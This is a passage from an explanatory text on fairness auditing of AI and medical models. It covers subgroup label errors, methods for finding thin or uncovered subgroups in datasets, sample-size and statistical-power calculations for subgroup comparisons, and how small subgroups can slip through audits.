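Here m is the fraction of these women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The method assigns a woman's true race an average probability of a_m if she has such a surname and a_o if she doesn't, and the average outcome is higher by δ for the women who don't. If a_o is 0.6, a_m is 0.1 and δ is 15 percentage points, the estimate is 1.6 points too high when m is 13% and 4.5 points too high when m is 40%. The bias tends to be largest where a group is small, because more of its members marry outside it. For the Democratic share among Asian women, Dasanaike predicts a bias of 3.0 to 4.1 points in states such as Montana and Maine, and 0.9 points in California.

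The corrections needed differ by country. In Lebanon, married women keep their surnames but vote where their husbands' families are registered, so the locality misleads instead. Among women registered on another sect's list, surname alone identified their sect correctly for 52.0%, but using both name and locality did so for only 29.4%.

### How wrong labels distort a comparison

Suppose a dataset has 9,000 people from a majority and 1,000 from a minority, and a model is wrong for 5% of the majority and 20% of the minority. The true gap in error rates is 15 percentage points. If 350 of the minority are mislabeled as majority, the measured gap depends on which 350 they are and on how many majority members are mislabeled as minority.

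| Labels | Labelled as minority | Measured minority error | Measured majority error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 15.0 points |
| 5% of the majority mislabelled | 1,100 | 13.9% | 5.6% | 8.3 points |
| 1% of the majority mislabelled | 740 | 18.2% | 5.6% | 12.6 points |
| 1% mislabelled, and the model errs on only 5% of the missed minority members | 740 | 25.3% | 5.0% | 20.3 points |

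In the second row, the count is nearly right, but the gap shrinks by almost half because 450 of the 1,100 people labelled as minority belong to the majority. In the third row, the count is much too low, but the gap is closer to the truth. In the last row, the gap is too large because the labels miss the minority members the model works best for.

Xin and colleagues found both effects in car insurance prices. In North Carolina, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters when race was self-reported. Mixing the groups through wrong labels would by itself have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with inferred race was $3.42. The labeling errors were related to the outcome because premiums and inferred labels both depend partly on address.

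### Guessing from faces

Software can also guess gender or race from a face, but its errors then enter the count. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's 2017 program classified about a third of the darker-skinned women as men. At that error rate, it would have undercounted darker-skinned women in a photo collection, making an already small subgroup look smaller.

Many people object to such guesses even when they are accurate. Nobody can see how a person identifies, and the people pictured have seldom agreed to be labelled. Some of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees thought that estimating only the make-up of a whole dataset, such as its percentage of women, might ease these concerns.

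If users of a platform treat each other differently based on the race they perceive, an auditor needs data on perceived race, even if it is a guess, because self-reported race may miss the problem. Estimating skin tone avoids a claim about identity, but it can't replace race because people of the same race vary widely in skin tone.

### Whether to collect the data at all

In Andrus and colleagues' study, almost every company that collected its own data had users' age and gender, but few had their race, except in employment, healthcare and parts of finance. European privacy law gives data about race special protection. US lenders must ask mortgage applicants their race but generally may not ask applicants for other credit. Some companies also feared that finding discrimination without a plan to fix it would expose them to lawsuits.

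The main argument for collecting such data is that people need it to notice disparities and fix them. In one hospital, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of information in Spanish. They might never have looked for a cause if the hospital had not recorded patients' language.

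Opponents fear that organisations will use the data against the people it describes. When a social media company asked users whether they would share more about themselves, they generally said no because they suspected the company would use the information to decide what to hide from them. Some interviewees did not trust their employers to use the data only for fairness checks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, critics of collecting racial data argued that without a commitment to act, people could use the figures to blame disadvantaged communities for their poor health. Detailed categories also make people easier to identify, as *The association of medical mistrust, clinical trial knowledge* notes, and the risk is greatest for the small subgroups whose data is scarcest.

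Some measures partly answer these fears. An outside body can hold the data and run the checks. A company can make an enforceable promise to use the data only for those checks, or study a sample of paid volunteers instead of asking every user. But an outside body would still have to decide which groups to examine, and might have no power to fix what it found. Andrus and colleagues want organisations to set a clear goal first and give the people described a say in how the data is used, rather than simply making collection easier. The sepsis case supports their view, since the data helped because the hospital could act on it.

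### Groups that nobody recorded

A model can also fail for people who share something the dataset does not record. One way to find these failures is to have software group similar instances and then measure the model's accuracy in each group. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) did this with chest X-rays. It found groups in which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% in most groups. Comparisons by recorded attributes had shown no such failures. The groups corresponded to visual features of the images rather than to sex, age or ethnicity, so a search like this cannot replace a check of named subgroups.

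Accuracy alone can mislead here. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a model for detecting enlarged hearts had an accuracy of 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, but the fraction of people with the condition also ranged from 8% to 61%. Sensitivity can mislead too. In one group the model detected 98.4% of cases but also wrongly flagged 98.3% of the people without the condition.

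Other methods search combinations of recorded attributes. Many require the user to divide age into bands, which can hide a problem that begins in the middle of a band. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this by ordering people by age and keeping a running total of how far each person's error is above or below the average. If errors are unrelated to age, the total fluctuates around zero. If errors change at some age, the total moves away from zero and turns back at that age. The method then splits the data there and searches each part again.

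Debelak tested the method on simulated essay scores in which the program's errors for a minority were shifted by half a standard deviation. With 500 essays, the method detected the shift 90.8% of the time when the minority had written 100, but only 31.5% when it had written 50. The method also had trouble isolating the cause when two attributes were related. In a simulation where boys and girls tended to choose different topics and the program penalised one topic, the method identified the topic alone as the cause in about two-thirds of runs.

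Any wide search will also produce false alarms. If a model worked equally well for everyone, separate tests of 240 cells at the usual 5% level would flag about 12 of them. FairTree uses a stricter threshold when it tests several attributes, which kept its false alarms near or below 5% in the simulations. When Debelak tuned SliceLine, an older method, to be sensitive, it flagged something 94% of the time with 100 essays and no real difference between groups. Developers should therefore test any group they discover this way on new data before concluding that the model fails its members.

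## How can a dataset be checked for missing or thin subgroups?

Once every instance has labels for attributes such as sex, age and ethnicity, an analyst can count the members of each subgroup. The analyst can then compare a subgroup's share of the dataset with its share of a population, or compare the count with a chosen minimum. A dataset may pass one check and fail the other. For example, a proportional dataset can still have very few members of a small minority.

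### Comparing shares

The simplest comparison is to divide a subgroup's share of the dataset by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means proportional representation, and a ratio of 0.5 means the subgroup has half the instances it would have in a proportional dataset. Clinical trial researchers call this the *participation-to-prevalence ratio* when the population is everyone with the disease. *Underrepresentation of Women in Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Trials* uses a common convention that a ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 is adequate.

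A large group's ratio can fall within that range even when a small group's ratio is far outside it. Suppose 90% of the people with a disease are women, and women make up 75% of the participants in a trial. The ratio for women is 0.83, which counts as adequate, but the ratio for men is 2.5.

The ratio also ignores chance. A *goodness-of-fit test* takes chance into account by comparing the observed number of instances in each subgroup with the number one would expect from the population shares:

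χ² = sum over subgroups of (observed − expected)² / expected

With two groups, random samples from the population give a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so analysts usually treat a higher value as a failure. Here are three datasets in which a subgroup's population share is 10%:

| Instances in dataset | Instances from subgroup | Ratio | χ² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.50 | 2.8 | Passes |
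| 1,000 | 50 | 0.50 | 27.8 | Fails |
| 1,000,000 | 99,000 | 0.99 | 11.1 | Fails |

The dataset of 100 passes with half the expected number of members, while the dataset of a million fails although it is almost exactly proportional. This is because the test measures only how unlikely a gap would be by chance, and with a million instances, a gap of 0.06 percentage points is enough to fail. Very few large datasets are random samples of a population, so nearly all of them would fail, whether or not the gap matters.

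Small trials have the opposite problem. In *Gaps in diversity and inclusion reporting*, a review of US trials for knee injuries, the ratio for women was above 1.2 in 6 of 13 trials, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. Reporting the ratio with a confidence interval is more useful. For the dataset of 100 in the table, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 1.13, so the subgroup might be anywhere from almost absent to slightly overrepresented in the source of the data.

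### Choosing the reference population

The result can depend heavily on which population the dataset is compared with. In *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*, Zaaijer and Groen (2026) compared women's share of 191 groups of trial participants with women's share of the people who have the disease being treated. The trials were for drugs that US regulators approved between 2015 and 2023. The shares did not differ significantly in 83 groups, while women were underrepresented in 64 and overrepresented in 44.

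Whether a subgroup appears underrepresented can depend on which population the dataset is compared with. In eight trials of drugs for complicated urinary tract infections, women made up 50% of participants on average. That is close to their 50.5% share of the US population in the census, but only 0.66 times their share of people with the disease, which Zaaijer and Groen put at 76%. The choice of population matters less for plaque psoriasis, a skin disease in which 53.8% of patients are women. Women made up 30.2% of participants in the psoriasis trials on average, which is too low compared with either population.

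For a drug trial, people with the disease are usually a better reference population than the census, but researchers can count only those whom doctors have diagnosed. Zaaijer and Groen point out that if women see doctors more often than men, women's share of diagnosed patients may be higher than their share of everyone with the disease. If doctors learned to recognise the disease from its symptoms in men, women's share may be too low. A trial that matches the diagnosed patients would repeat either error.

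The source of the reference figures can also narrow the population they cover. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* estimated from claims to two US public insurance programmes that 22.9% of people with a common form of glaucoma were Black and 53.7% were female. Those claims omit people with other insurance or none. Location matters too, so *Twenty years of participation of racialised groups in type 2 diabetes* compared each trial's participants with people who had diabetes in the countries where the trial recruited.

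For a product, the natural reference is the people expected to use it. Current customers can be a poor reference, even though the company already has data on them. If a speech program works badly for people with a certain accent, many of them will have stopped using it, and a dataset that matches the remaining customers will include too few of them.

*Measuring Representativeness in Clinical Trials* warns that if funding or approval depends on meeting a target ratio, researchers may game recruitment to reach it and may overlook differences within a community.

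Shares of single attributes can also look right when a combination is missing. A dataset of 50 young women and 50 old men is half female and half old, but has no old women. An analyst can check the share of old women only if there are figures for that combination in the reference population. A minimum count doesn't require a reference population, so it is easier to apply to intersectional subgroups.

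### Finding the broadest thin groups

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a method for finding subgroups with fewer than the minimum number of instances. The method reports only the broadest such groups, because a full list would be long and repetitive. If a dataset has too few Hispanic people, it also has too few Hispanic women, too few old Hispanic women, and so on.

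A *pattern* describes a group by giving each attribute either a value or an X, which means any value. With the attributes sex, age and ethnicity, FXB means women of any age from ethnicity B. A pattern's coverage is the number of instances that match it. The analyst chooses a threshold, τ, and a pattern is uncovered if its coverage is below τ.

Replacing one value in a pattern with X gives a *parent*, which is a broader group. FXB has two parents, all women (FXX) and everyone from ethnicity B (XXB). Replacing an X with a value gives a *child*, such as old women from ethnicity B. A child cannot have more instances than its parent, so every child of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered. A *maximal uncovered pattern* is an uncovered pattern whose parents all reach the threshold.

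Suppose a dataset of 900 people has the following counts, and τ is 50:

| | Ethnicity A | Ethnicity B |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 200 | 20 |
| Old women | 150 | 5 |
| Young men | 250 | 60 |
| Old men | 200 | 15 |

Every group defined by a single attribute has at least 50 people: 375 women, 525 men, 530 young people, 370 old people, 800 people from A and 100 from B. Among the combinations of two attributes, only women from B (25) and old people from B (20) are below 50. All their parents have at least 100 people, so both are maximal uncovered patterns. Young women, old women and old men from B are also below 50, but the method does not list them because they are children of these two patterns.

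The result depends on the threshold τ. If τ were 10, the only maximal uncovered pattern would be old women of ethnicity B, and if it were 150, the only one would be everyone of ethnicity B.

Choosing carefully whom to add can reduce the number of new people needed. Women of B are 25 short of the threshold and old people of B are 30 short, so filling the two gaps separately would take 55 people. Old women of B belong to both groups, so adding 30 of them is enough, bringing the women to 55 and the old people to 50. Finding the smallest possible addition is computationally hard when there are many patterns. Asudeh and colleagues therefore use a *greedy* method, which repeatedly picks the kind of person who fits the most remaining patterns. Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh (2024) use similar reasoning in *Chameleon* to decide which artificial images to generate.

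The repair still leaves three groups within B below the threshold of 50, with 20 young women, 35 old women and 15 old men. Since all their parents are now covered, these three become the new maximal uncovered patterns. Bringing every combination up to 50 would have taken 110 new people instead of 30. The repair also changes the mix within each group. Old women were 5 of the 25 women of B before the repair and are 35 of the 55 afterwards, so an unweighted average for women of B would now mostly describe old women.

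Someone who knows the subject must also review the list, because some combinations are impossible or irrelevant. No dataset needs 50 pregnant men.

### Searching many combinations

A computer can check the 27 patterns in this example instantly, but the number of patterns grows quickly. An attribute with five values contributes six options to a pattern, because X is also an option, so ten such attributes give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million patterns. Asudeh and colleagues offer three ways to avoid checking them all:

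- *Pattern-Breaker* starts with the whole dataset and divides it into narrower groups. When it finds an uncovered pattern, it ignores everything narrower. It is slow when most patterns are covered, because it has to go through them first.
- *Pattern-Combiner* starts with the narrowest groups and adds their counts together to get the counts for broader ones. When it finds a covered pattern, it ignores everything broader. It is slow when most patterns are uncovered.
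- *DeepDiver* moves quickly to narrower groups until it finds an uncovered pattern, then moves back through uncovered parents until it reaches a maximal one. It can then rule out everything broader, which must be covered, and everything narrower, which cannot be maximal.

DeepDiver was usually the fastest in the tests. On a million Airbnb listings with up to 17 attributes, all three methods finished within two minutes. When DeepDiver searched only for groups defined by one or two attributes, it handled 35 attributes in about ten seconds.

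No method can be fast in every case, because the list of maximal uncovered patterns can be enormous. For example, suppose 20 people answer 20 yes-or-no questions, each person answers yes to a different question and no to all the others, and τ is 11. A pattern that requires "no" to ten of the questions excludes the ten people who answered yes to one of them. The other ten people match it, so it is uncovered. Dropping any one requirement raises the number of matches to 11, so the pattern is maximal. There are 184,756 such patterns, one for each way to choose ten questions out of 20. Each pattern that requires only a single "yes" is also maximal, which adds 20 more.

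With n people and n questions, where n is even and τ = n/2 + 1, the total is n + C(n, n/2), where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the questions. Asudeh and colleagues end their proof by saying that this total is greater than 2ⁿ, which is false. For n = 20, the total is 184,776, while 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Their conclusion still holds because the total is at least 2ⁿ/(n + 1), so it grows exponentially.

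Real data can produce long lists too. A search of 1,000 Airbnb listings, with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50, found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns, but fewer than 40 of them combined just two attributes. Asudeh and colleagues suggest dealing with the broadest gaps first, since a shortage of Black men is usually more serious than a shortage of single Black men over 60. This is sensible when data is expensive, but the search should still include combinations of attributes, because the highest error rates in *Gender Shades* were for a combination of two.

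### The criminal-records experiment

Asudeh and colleagues tried the method on records of 6,889 people, published by the news organisation ProPublica, from COMPAS, a US system that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The attributes were sex, age (four bands), race (four categories) and marital status (seven categories), and the threshold was only 10.

Each attribute value passed on its own, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, including 19 that combined just two attributes. One pattern was Hispanic and widowed. The dataset had only two such people, and both had offended more than once, so a model trained on it might predict that any widowed Hispanic person will reoffend.

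Asudeh and colleagues filled the gaps in combinations of two attributes by first ruling out adding people whose marital status was unknown or people under 20 who were not single. They then used the greedy method to choose five kinds of people to add, such as widowed Hispanic people aged 20 to 40.

They also tested whether a thin subgroup harms a model. They trained a decision tree, a simple model that makes predictions through a series of questions, to identify repeat offenders from the same four attributes. They set aside 20 of the dataset's 100 Hispanic women for testing and trained the model with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the others. With none, its accuracy was 76% overall but below 50% for Hispanic women. Accuracy for Hispanic women improved as they added more, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed the same.

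The experiment also suggests that subgroups of similar size can suffer to different degrees. When Asudeh and colleagues removed everyone in a subgroup from the training data, accuracy was 39% for women in the "other races" category and 59% for men. They infer that those men were more similar to the rest of the dataset.

With only 20 Hispanic women in the test, each one changes the accuracy for that group by five percentage points. If the model was right for 10 of them, the 95% interval would be about 27% to 73%. The experiment is reasonable evidence that leaving out a subgroup can lower accuracy for that subgroup, but it cannot show that 40 is enough, even for this dataset.

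### Where the threshold of 30 comes from

Asudeh and colleagues let the user choose τ, but mention a rule of thumb of about 30. They attribute it to the *central limit theorem*, by which averages from large random samples approximately follow a bell-shaped curve. They also cite Seymour Sudman's 1976 textbook *Applied Sampling* for a minimum of 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup.

People who repeat the rule leave out important conditions. *Determining Sample Size* (Israel, 1992), a guide for people who evaluate programmes for farmers, gives Sudman's advice more fully: at least 100 people in each major subgroup and 20 to 50 in each minor one. It also cites the statistician Leslie Kish, who considered 30 to 200 people sufficient if 20% to 80% of them have the attribute being measured. Kish warned that skewed data may require more.

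Sudman's book also has tables of sample sizes for different kinds of surveys. *Resampling* reprints one in which national studies with many subgroup analyses typically have 2,500 people or more. According to *How Large a Sample?*, these sizes come from other opinion surveys, so they show common practice, not how many people a study needs.

The central limit theorem helps explain when a standard formula for a confidence interval works, but the interval can still be wide. If half of 30 people answer yes to a question, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. If a disease affects 5% of a subgroup, a random sample of 30 has about a one in five chance of including nobody who is ill. A sample with no ill people cannot be used to estimate how often a model detects the disease in that subgroup.

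It is better to base the threshold on how the data will be used. For testing a model, the threshold depends on the precision needed. For training, *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) describes setting it by studying when a model overfits (roughly, memorises its examples) or underfits (roughly, fails to learn the pattern in them).

### Ages and other continuous attributes

Patterns require categories, so an analyst must divide age or income into bands. This can put a 35-year-old and a 36-year-old in different groups while grouping people of 65 and 90 together. A band for everyone 65 and over might include 300 people and easily pass a threshold of 50, even though nearly all of them are under 75.

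*Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) instead rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, and counts a point as covered if at least k instances lie within a distance ρ of it. The default values for two attributes are k = 30 and ρ = 0.1. If these values were applied to age alone, in a dataset of people aged 20 to 100, the distance would be eight years, so a person of 83 would be covered if the dataset had at least 30 people aged 75 to 91.

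They compared this with dividing the data into a grid and searching it with DeepDiver. In a test with 100 points from a road map of Denmark, the grid method labelled more than 58% of the uncovered points as covered, however coarse or fine the grid was. But that comparison assumes the distance-based definition is correct, and the definition also involves arbitrary choices. For example, if the data include both age and income, someone has to decide how many years of age count as equal to a given difference in income.

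A thin region does not always lead to a bad model. In another experiment, the same team trained models to classify points in a picture as cat or background, after removing the training points around one ear. The models drew the cat's outline straight across the gap, and the best of them missed 54% of the cat's points there, compared with less than 5% overall. But Shahbazi and colleagues report that when the missing patch was far from the outline, the models did almost as well there as elsewhere.

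Having few people from a subgroup in a dataset can be harmless if the pattern that holds for everyone else also holds for them. But those few people provide little evidence of whether it does, so developers need more data or other knowledge to find out.

### Images without labels

Many photograph collections have no labels describing the people in them. Paying someone to label every image is expensive, and labelling software can be very inaccurate for small groups. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, applied a gender classifier to 3,000 faces, of which 20 were women's. The classifier was right for 96.5% of the images, but only 8% of the people it labelled as women were women. These figures imply that it labelled 100 people as women, of whom 92 were men, and missed 12 of the 20 women. A check that used these labels and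 required at least 50 women would have passed the dataset.

Their alternative is to show a worker up to 50 images at once and ask whether at least one of them shows a woman. If the answer is no, the set needs no further checking. If it is yes, the method splits the set in half and asks about each half. When the first half has no women, the second must have at least one, so the method can skip that question. Each separate set with a yes contains at least one woman, so the method can stop once it has found τ such sets.

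In a dataset of 1,522 images, including 215 of women, this method took 74 questions to confirm that there were at least 50 images of women. Asking about one image at a time took 342 questions. Three workers answered each question, and the majority decided. Across all the experiments with paid workers, 1.36% of individual answers were wrong, and the total cost was about $53.

Confirming that a group is too small takes more work, because someone has to look at every image. For N images in sets of n, this takes at least N/n questions, or 2,000 for 100,000 images in sets of 50. The maximum grows roughly in proportion to N/n + τ log n, where τ is the threshold. The method needs the most questions when the true count is close to the threshold. Asking about several rare groups together can save some questions, because if the combined group is below the threshold, each group in it must be too.

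A classifier can reduce the work if people check its answers. Workers look at the images it labelled as women and say whether any shows someone who is not a woman. On one set of images, the classifier was right about 99.5% of the people it labelled as women, and this method reduced the number of questions from 80 to 14. On another set, the same classifier was right about only 52% of them, and the method raised the number of questions from 51 to 97.

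### Counting people, not records

All these methods count instances, so they can overstate how well a subgroup is covered when one person contributes many. FERET, one of the face collections that Mousavi and colleagues used, has 14,126 images of 1,199 people, or about 12 images each. At that rate, five women would be enough to pass a threshold of 50 images. Another experiment trained a model to detect drowsy drivers on 26,480 images of eyes from a collection that covers only 37 people.

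Repetition also distorts the goodness-of-fit test, which assumes instances are independent. If everyone in a dataset contributes ten photographs instead of one, χ² becomes ten times as large. The dataset of 100 people in the first table would have 1,000 instances, 50 of them from the subgroup, and would fail the test it had passed. An analyst should therefore use a patient number or another identifier to count each person once before applying the test or a threshold.

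## How many people per subgroup are needed to test a model?

The number needed depends on whether a developer wants to estimate how well a model works for one subgroup or find out whether it works worse for that subgroup than for another. The comparison can take about five times as many people. When the measure is sensitivity, only people with the disease count in either case, and they may be a small fraction of the subgroup.

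### Estimating the score for one subgroup

Suppose a model detects a fraction p of the true cases in a subgroup, and a test includes n of those cases. The measured sensitivity will differ from p by chance. If the developer repeated the test many times with different people, the results would vary with a standard deviation, called the *standard error*, of

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the results would be within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. To estimate the sensitivity to within a distance d, the developer sets 1.96 standard errors equal to d and solves for n:

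n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a distance of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 true cases. If 10% of the subgroup has the disease, the test needs about 1,390 people from the subgroup. Halving the distance to 2.5 points quadruples both numbers.

The formula requires a guess at p, the sensitivity that the test is meant to measure. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, so 385 true cases are enough for a margin of 5 points whatever the sensitivity is.

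Many subgroups in real tests are much smaller than this. Suppose a test includes 50 people from a subgroup and the model is right about 45 of them. For small samples, statisticians often use the *Wilson interval*:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the measured fraction and z is 1.96. With 45 right answers out of 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the model's error rate could be anywhere from about one person in 25 to one in five.

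That interval is for accuracy. Sensitivity is calculated only from the people who are ill, so if 10% of the 50 are ill, it is based on five people. If the model detected all five, the Wilson interval would run from 57% to 100%. The simpler formula, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, would give 100% with no uncertainty.

### Detecting a gap between two subgroups

Now suppose the model's true sensitivity is 90% for one group and 85% for another, and each has n true cases in the test. The difference between the two measured values has a standard error of

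standard error of the gap = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

A conventional test calls a gap significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, chance would push the measured gap below the line about half the time, so the test would have a power of 50%. For a power of 80%, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above the line, or 2.8 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

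n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / gap²

For 90% and 85%, this is 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 true cases in each group. That is about five times 139, because both groups' scores are now uncertain, which multiplies the number by 2.4, and requiring 80% power doubles it. A developer with only 139 true cases in each group would detect this gap about a quarter of the time.

At a prevalence of 10%, finding 680 true cases in each group takes about 6,800 people per group. If one group is 2% of the population, a developer who samples at random needs about 340,000 records to get that many of its members. That sample would also include about 33,000 true cases from everyone else, so the developer would know the majority's score almost exactly. This precision lowers the requirement to between 160,000 and 200,000 records, depending on the statistical test used. Deliberately sampling more people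 from the small group requires far fewer records.

| True cases in each group | 95% interval if the model detects 90% | Smallest gap below 90% detected with 80% power | Members needed from each group at 10% prevalence | Random records needed if a group is 2% of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 29 points | 300 | 15,000 |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 22 points | 500 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 15 points | 1,000 | 50,000 |
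| 139 | 84% to 94% | 12 points | 1,390 | 69,500 |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 8 points | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 680 | 88% to 92% | 5 points | 6,800 | 340,000 |

The gaps in the first two rows are rough, because the formula is an approximation that works less well for small counts.

The size of the gap matters more than anything else in the formula. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 200 true cases in each group, while detecting a drop to 88% takes about 3,800. Someone therefore has to decide how large a gap would be harmful before calculating how many people are needed.

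These numbers are also for a single comparison. A developer who makes 20 comparisons might lower the significance level from 5% to 0.25% to avoid false alarms. Detecting the gap between 90% and 85% would then take about 1,300 true cases in each group.

### The minimum detectable difference

The third column of the table gives the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true difference that a test of a given size detects with a chosen power. It is useful when the data already exist and the developer cannot choose n. If two groups have n₁ and n₂ true cases and similar scores near p, it is approximately

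minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In this formula, the minimum detectable difference depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 50 true cases in each group, it is about 22 points. Adding an unlimited number of cases from the majority group would lower it only to about 18 points.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, report the minimum detectable difference next to every gap they measure. In their simulated patient records, a model's error rates differed between age groups by 11 points on average, but the difference was not significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 true cases, so the minimum detectable difference was 33 points. The test would usually have missed a gap twice as large as the measured one.

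A developer who wants to claim that a model treats two groups equally needs a different test, called an *equivalence test*. The developer starts by assuming that the gap between the groups is too large, then checks whether the data rule this out. If the true sensitivity is 90% in both groups, the developer needs about 620 true cases in each to have 80% power to show that the gap is under 5 points, so a small test will usually fail to show equivalence.

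### Cases of the rarer outcome set the limit

If 10% of a subgroup of 1,000 people are ill, a test can use the 100 ill people to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 points. It can use the other 900 to estimate a false-alarm rate of 10% to within about 2 points.

For example, one tuberculosis dataset in Walston and colleagues' review of radiology software had 5,887 patients, but only 0.3% of them (fewer than 20 people) had the disease. Another had 929 patients, more than half of whom had it. If tuberculosis was equally common in men and women, the smaller dataset had enough cases of each sex to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. At the larger dataset's prevalence, the same precision would require more than 51,000 patients of each sex.

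When an outcome is common, a subgroup may include few people without it. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) tested models on Californian mortgage applications, about 90% of which lenders had approved. The test data included 299 applications from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, but lenders had denied only 32 of these, so any estimate of how often a model wrongly approves applicants from this subgroup depends on those 32 applications.

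Repeated records from the same person reduce the number further. Zhang and Chu also used hospital records from patients with diabetes. Of the 13,998 patients in the test data, 3,266 had more than one stay. In the smallest racial group for which they calculated error rates, 31 readmissions came from 24 patients. When they treated patients rather than stays as the independent units, some intervals became up to 1.7 times as wide.

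### What published tests of medical software report

Walston and colleagues collected 545 published studies that tested 252 commercial AI products for radiology on patients who were not in the products' training data. They searched a register of products approved for sale in Europe and a database of medical papers, up to November 2024. Only 77 of the studies reported both the number of patients and the product's performance for groups defined by sex, age or race. These 77 studies covered 52 products, so none of the studies reported both for the other 200.

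| | Studies to which it applied | Gave the number of patients in each group | Also gave performance for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 453 | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 545 | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 545 | 45 | 8 |

Comparing results by sex was relevant to fewer studies because 92 concerned organs such as the breast or prostate. Most of the remaining studies stated how many men and women they had tested, so they could have reported separate results with little extra work. Separate results by race would have been harder to produce because only 45 studies reported race, and 12 of those acknowledged that most of their patients belonged to one group.

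Reporting of subgroup results did not clearly improve over time. The odds that a study included them rose by an estimated 3.9% a year, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.1% to a rise of 12.7%. Over ten years, that range runs from a drop of a third to more than a tripling, so real progress is possible. Studies did become more likely to describe their patients' demographics. Neither sponsorship by the manufacturer nor financial ties between the authors and the manufacturer made a detectable difference.

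Some companies may also have unpublished subgroup results, because regulators do not require them to publish the evidence they submit for approval. One author did most of the searching and selection, which makes mistakes more likely.

Walston and colleagues checked whether published datasets for software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays were large enough to compare men and women. They chose this software because the World Health Organization recommends a sensitivity of about 90% and because studies often state how many patients had the disease. They found 21 datasets in 16 studies and judged that 14 might be too small. In one, from Lesotho and South Africa, 10% of the 1,232 patients had tuberculosis. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs 1,399 patients of each sex at that prevalence, but this one had 553 men and 679 women.

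They call the 14 datasets "underpowered", but their minimum of 139 true cases of each sex is only enough to estimate each sex's sensitivity to within 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gap in sensitivity between the sexes takes 680 true cases of each. If tuberculosis was equally common in men and women, only the two largest datasets, with 12,890 and 23,954 patients, had that many, so 19 of the 21 were too small.

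### How a failing subgroup gets through an audit

An auditor might check only that a system's overall failure rate is below a limit. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) uses hypothetical numbers to calculate what can happen to a small subgroup in such an audit.

In the example, the limit is a failure rate of 5%. An auditor draws 400 records at random and passes the system if it fails on no more than 11 of them. A system whose true failure rate is 5% or higher has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. If a system fails on 15% of the records from a subgroup that makes up 1% of the total, and on 2% of all other records, its overall failure rate is 2.13% and it passes the audit 85% of the time.

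A larger audit makes this worse. With 1,600 records, the system passes almost every time, because its overall failure rate is below 5% and a larger sample measures that rate more precisely.

Separate results for the subgroup would not help in the audit of 400 either, because the audit would include about four people from the subgroup. To pass by the same standard, a system needs to be tested on at least 72 records from a subgroup, even if it gets them all right, because a system that fails 5% of the time has a 2.6% chance of getting all of 71 records right.

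deVadoss then asks how many records an auditor needs to give the subgroup its own guarantee. The answer is 312, if a system that fails on 2% of the subgroup's records should have at least an 80% chance of passing. It could fail on at most eight of the 312. In a random draw, the total depends on the subgroup's share:

| Subgroup's share | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing an audit of 400 | Random records needed for a guarantee |
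|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 85% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 63% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 33% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.6% | 4% | 1,560 |

A guarantee that covers several subgroups at once requires more records from each, because every extra test is another chance to pass a bad system by luck. An auditor who checks ten subgroups can limit the chance of a wrong pass to 0.25% for each, instead of 2.5%. The minimum for a subgroup with no failures then rises from 72 records to 117.

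deVadoss concludes that rules for decisions about individuals should either pay for audits that sample each subgroup separately or state plainly that the guarantee covers only the total. The second option is honest, but it offers nothing to the people in the subgroup.

### Verdicts that depend on a few people

Zhang and Chu tested how often this kind of uncertainty affects audits of real data, using four public datasets on income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. The test sets had about 20,000 to 76,000 records. For each of three models, they compared groups by sex and race, and in some datasets by ethnicity or age. A model passed if the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was at most 5 percentage points. They applied this rule once to the fraction of people the model selected and once to its error rates, for 60 verdicts in total.

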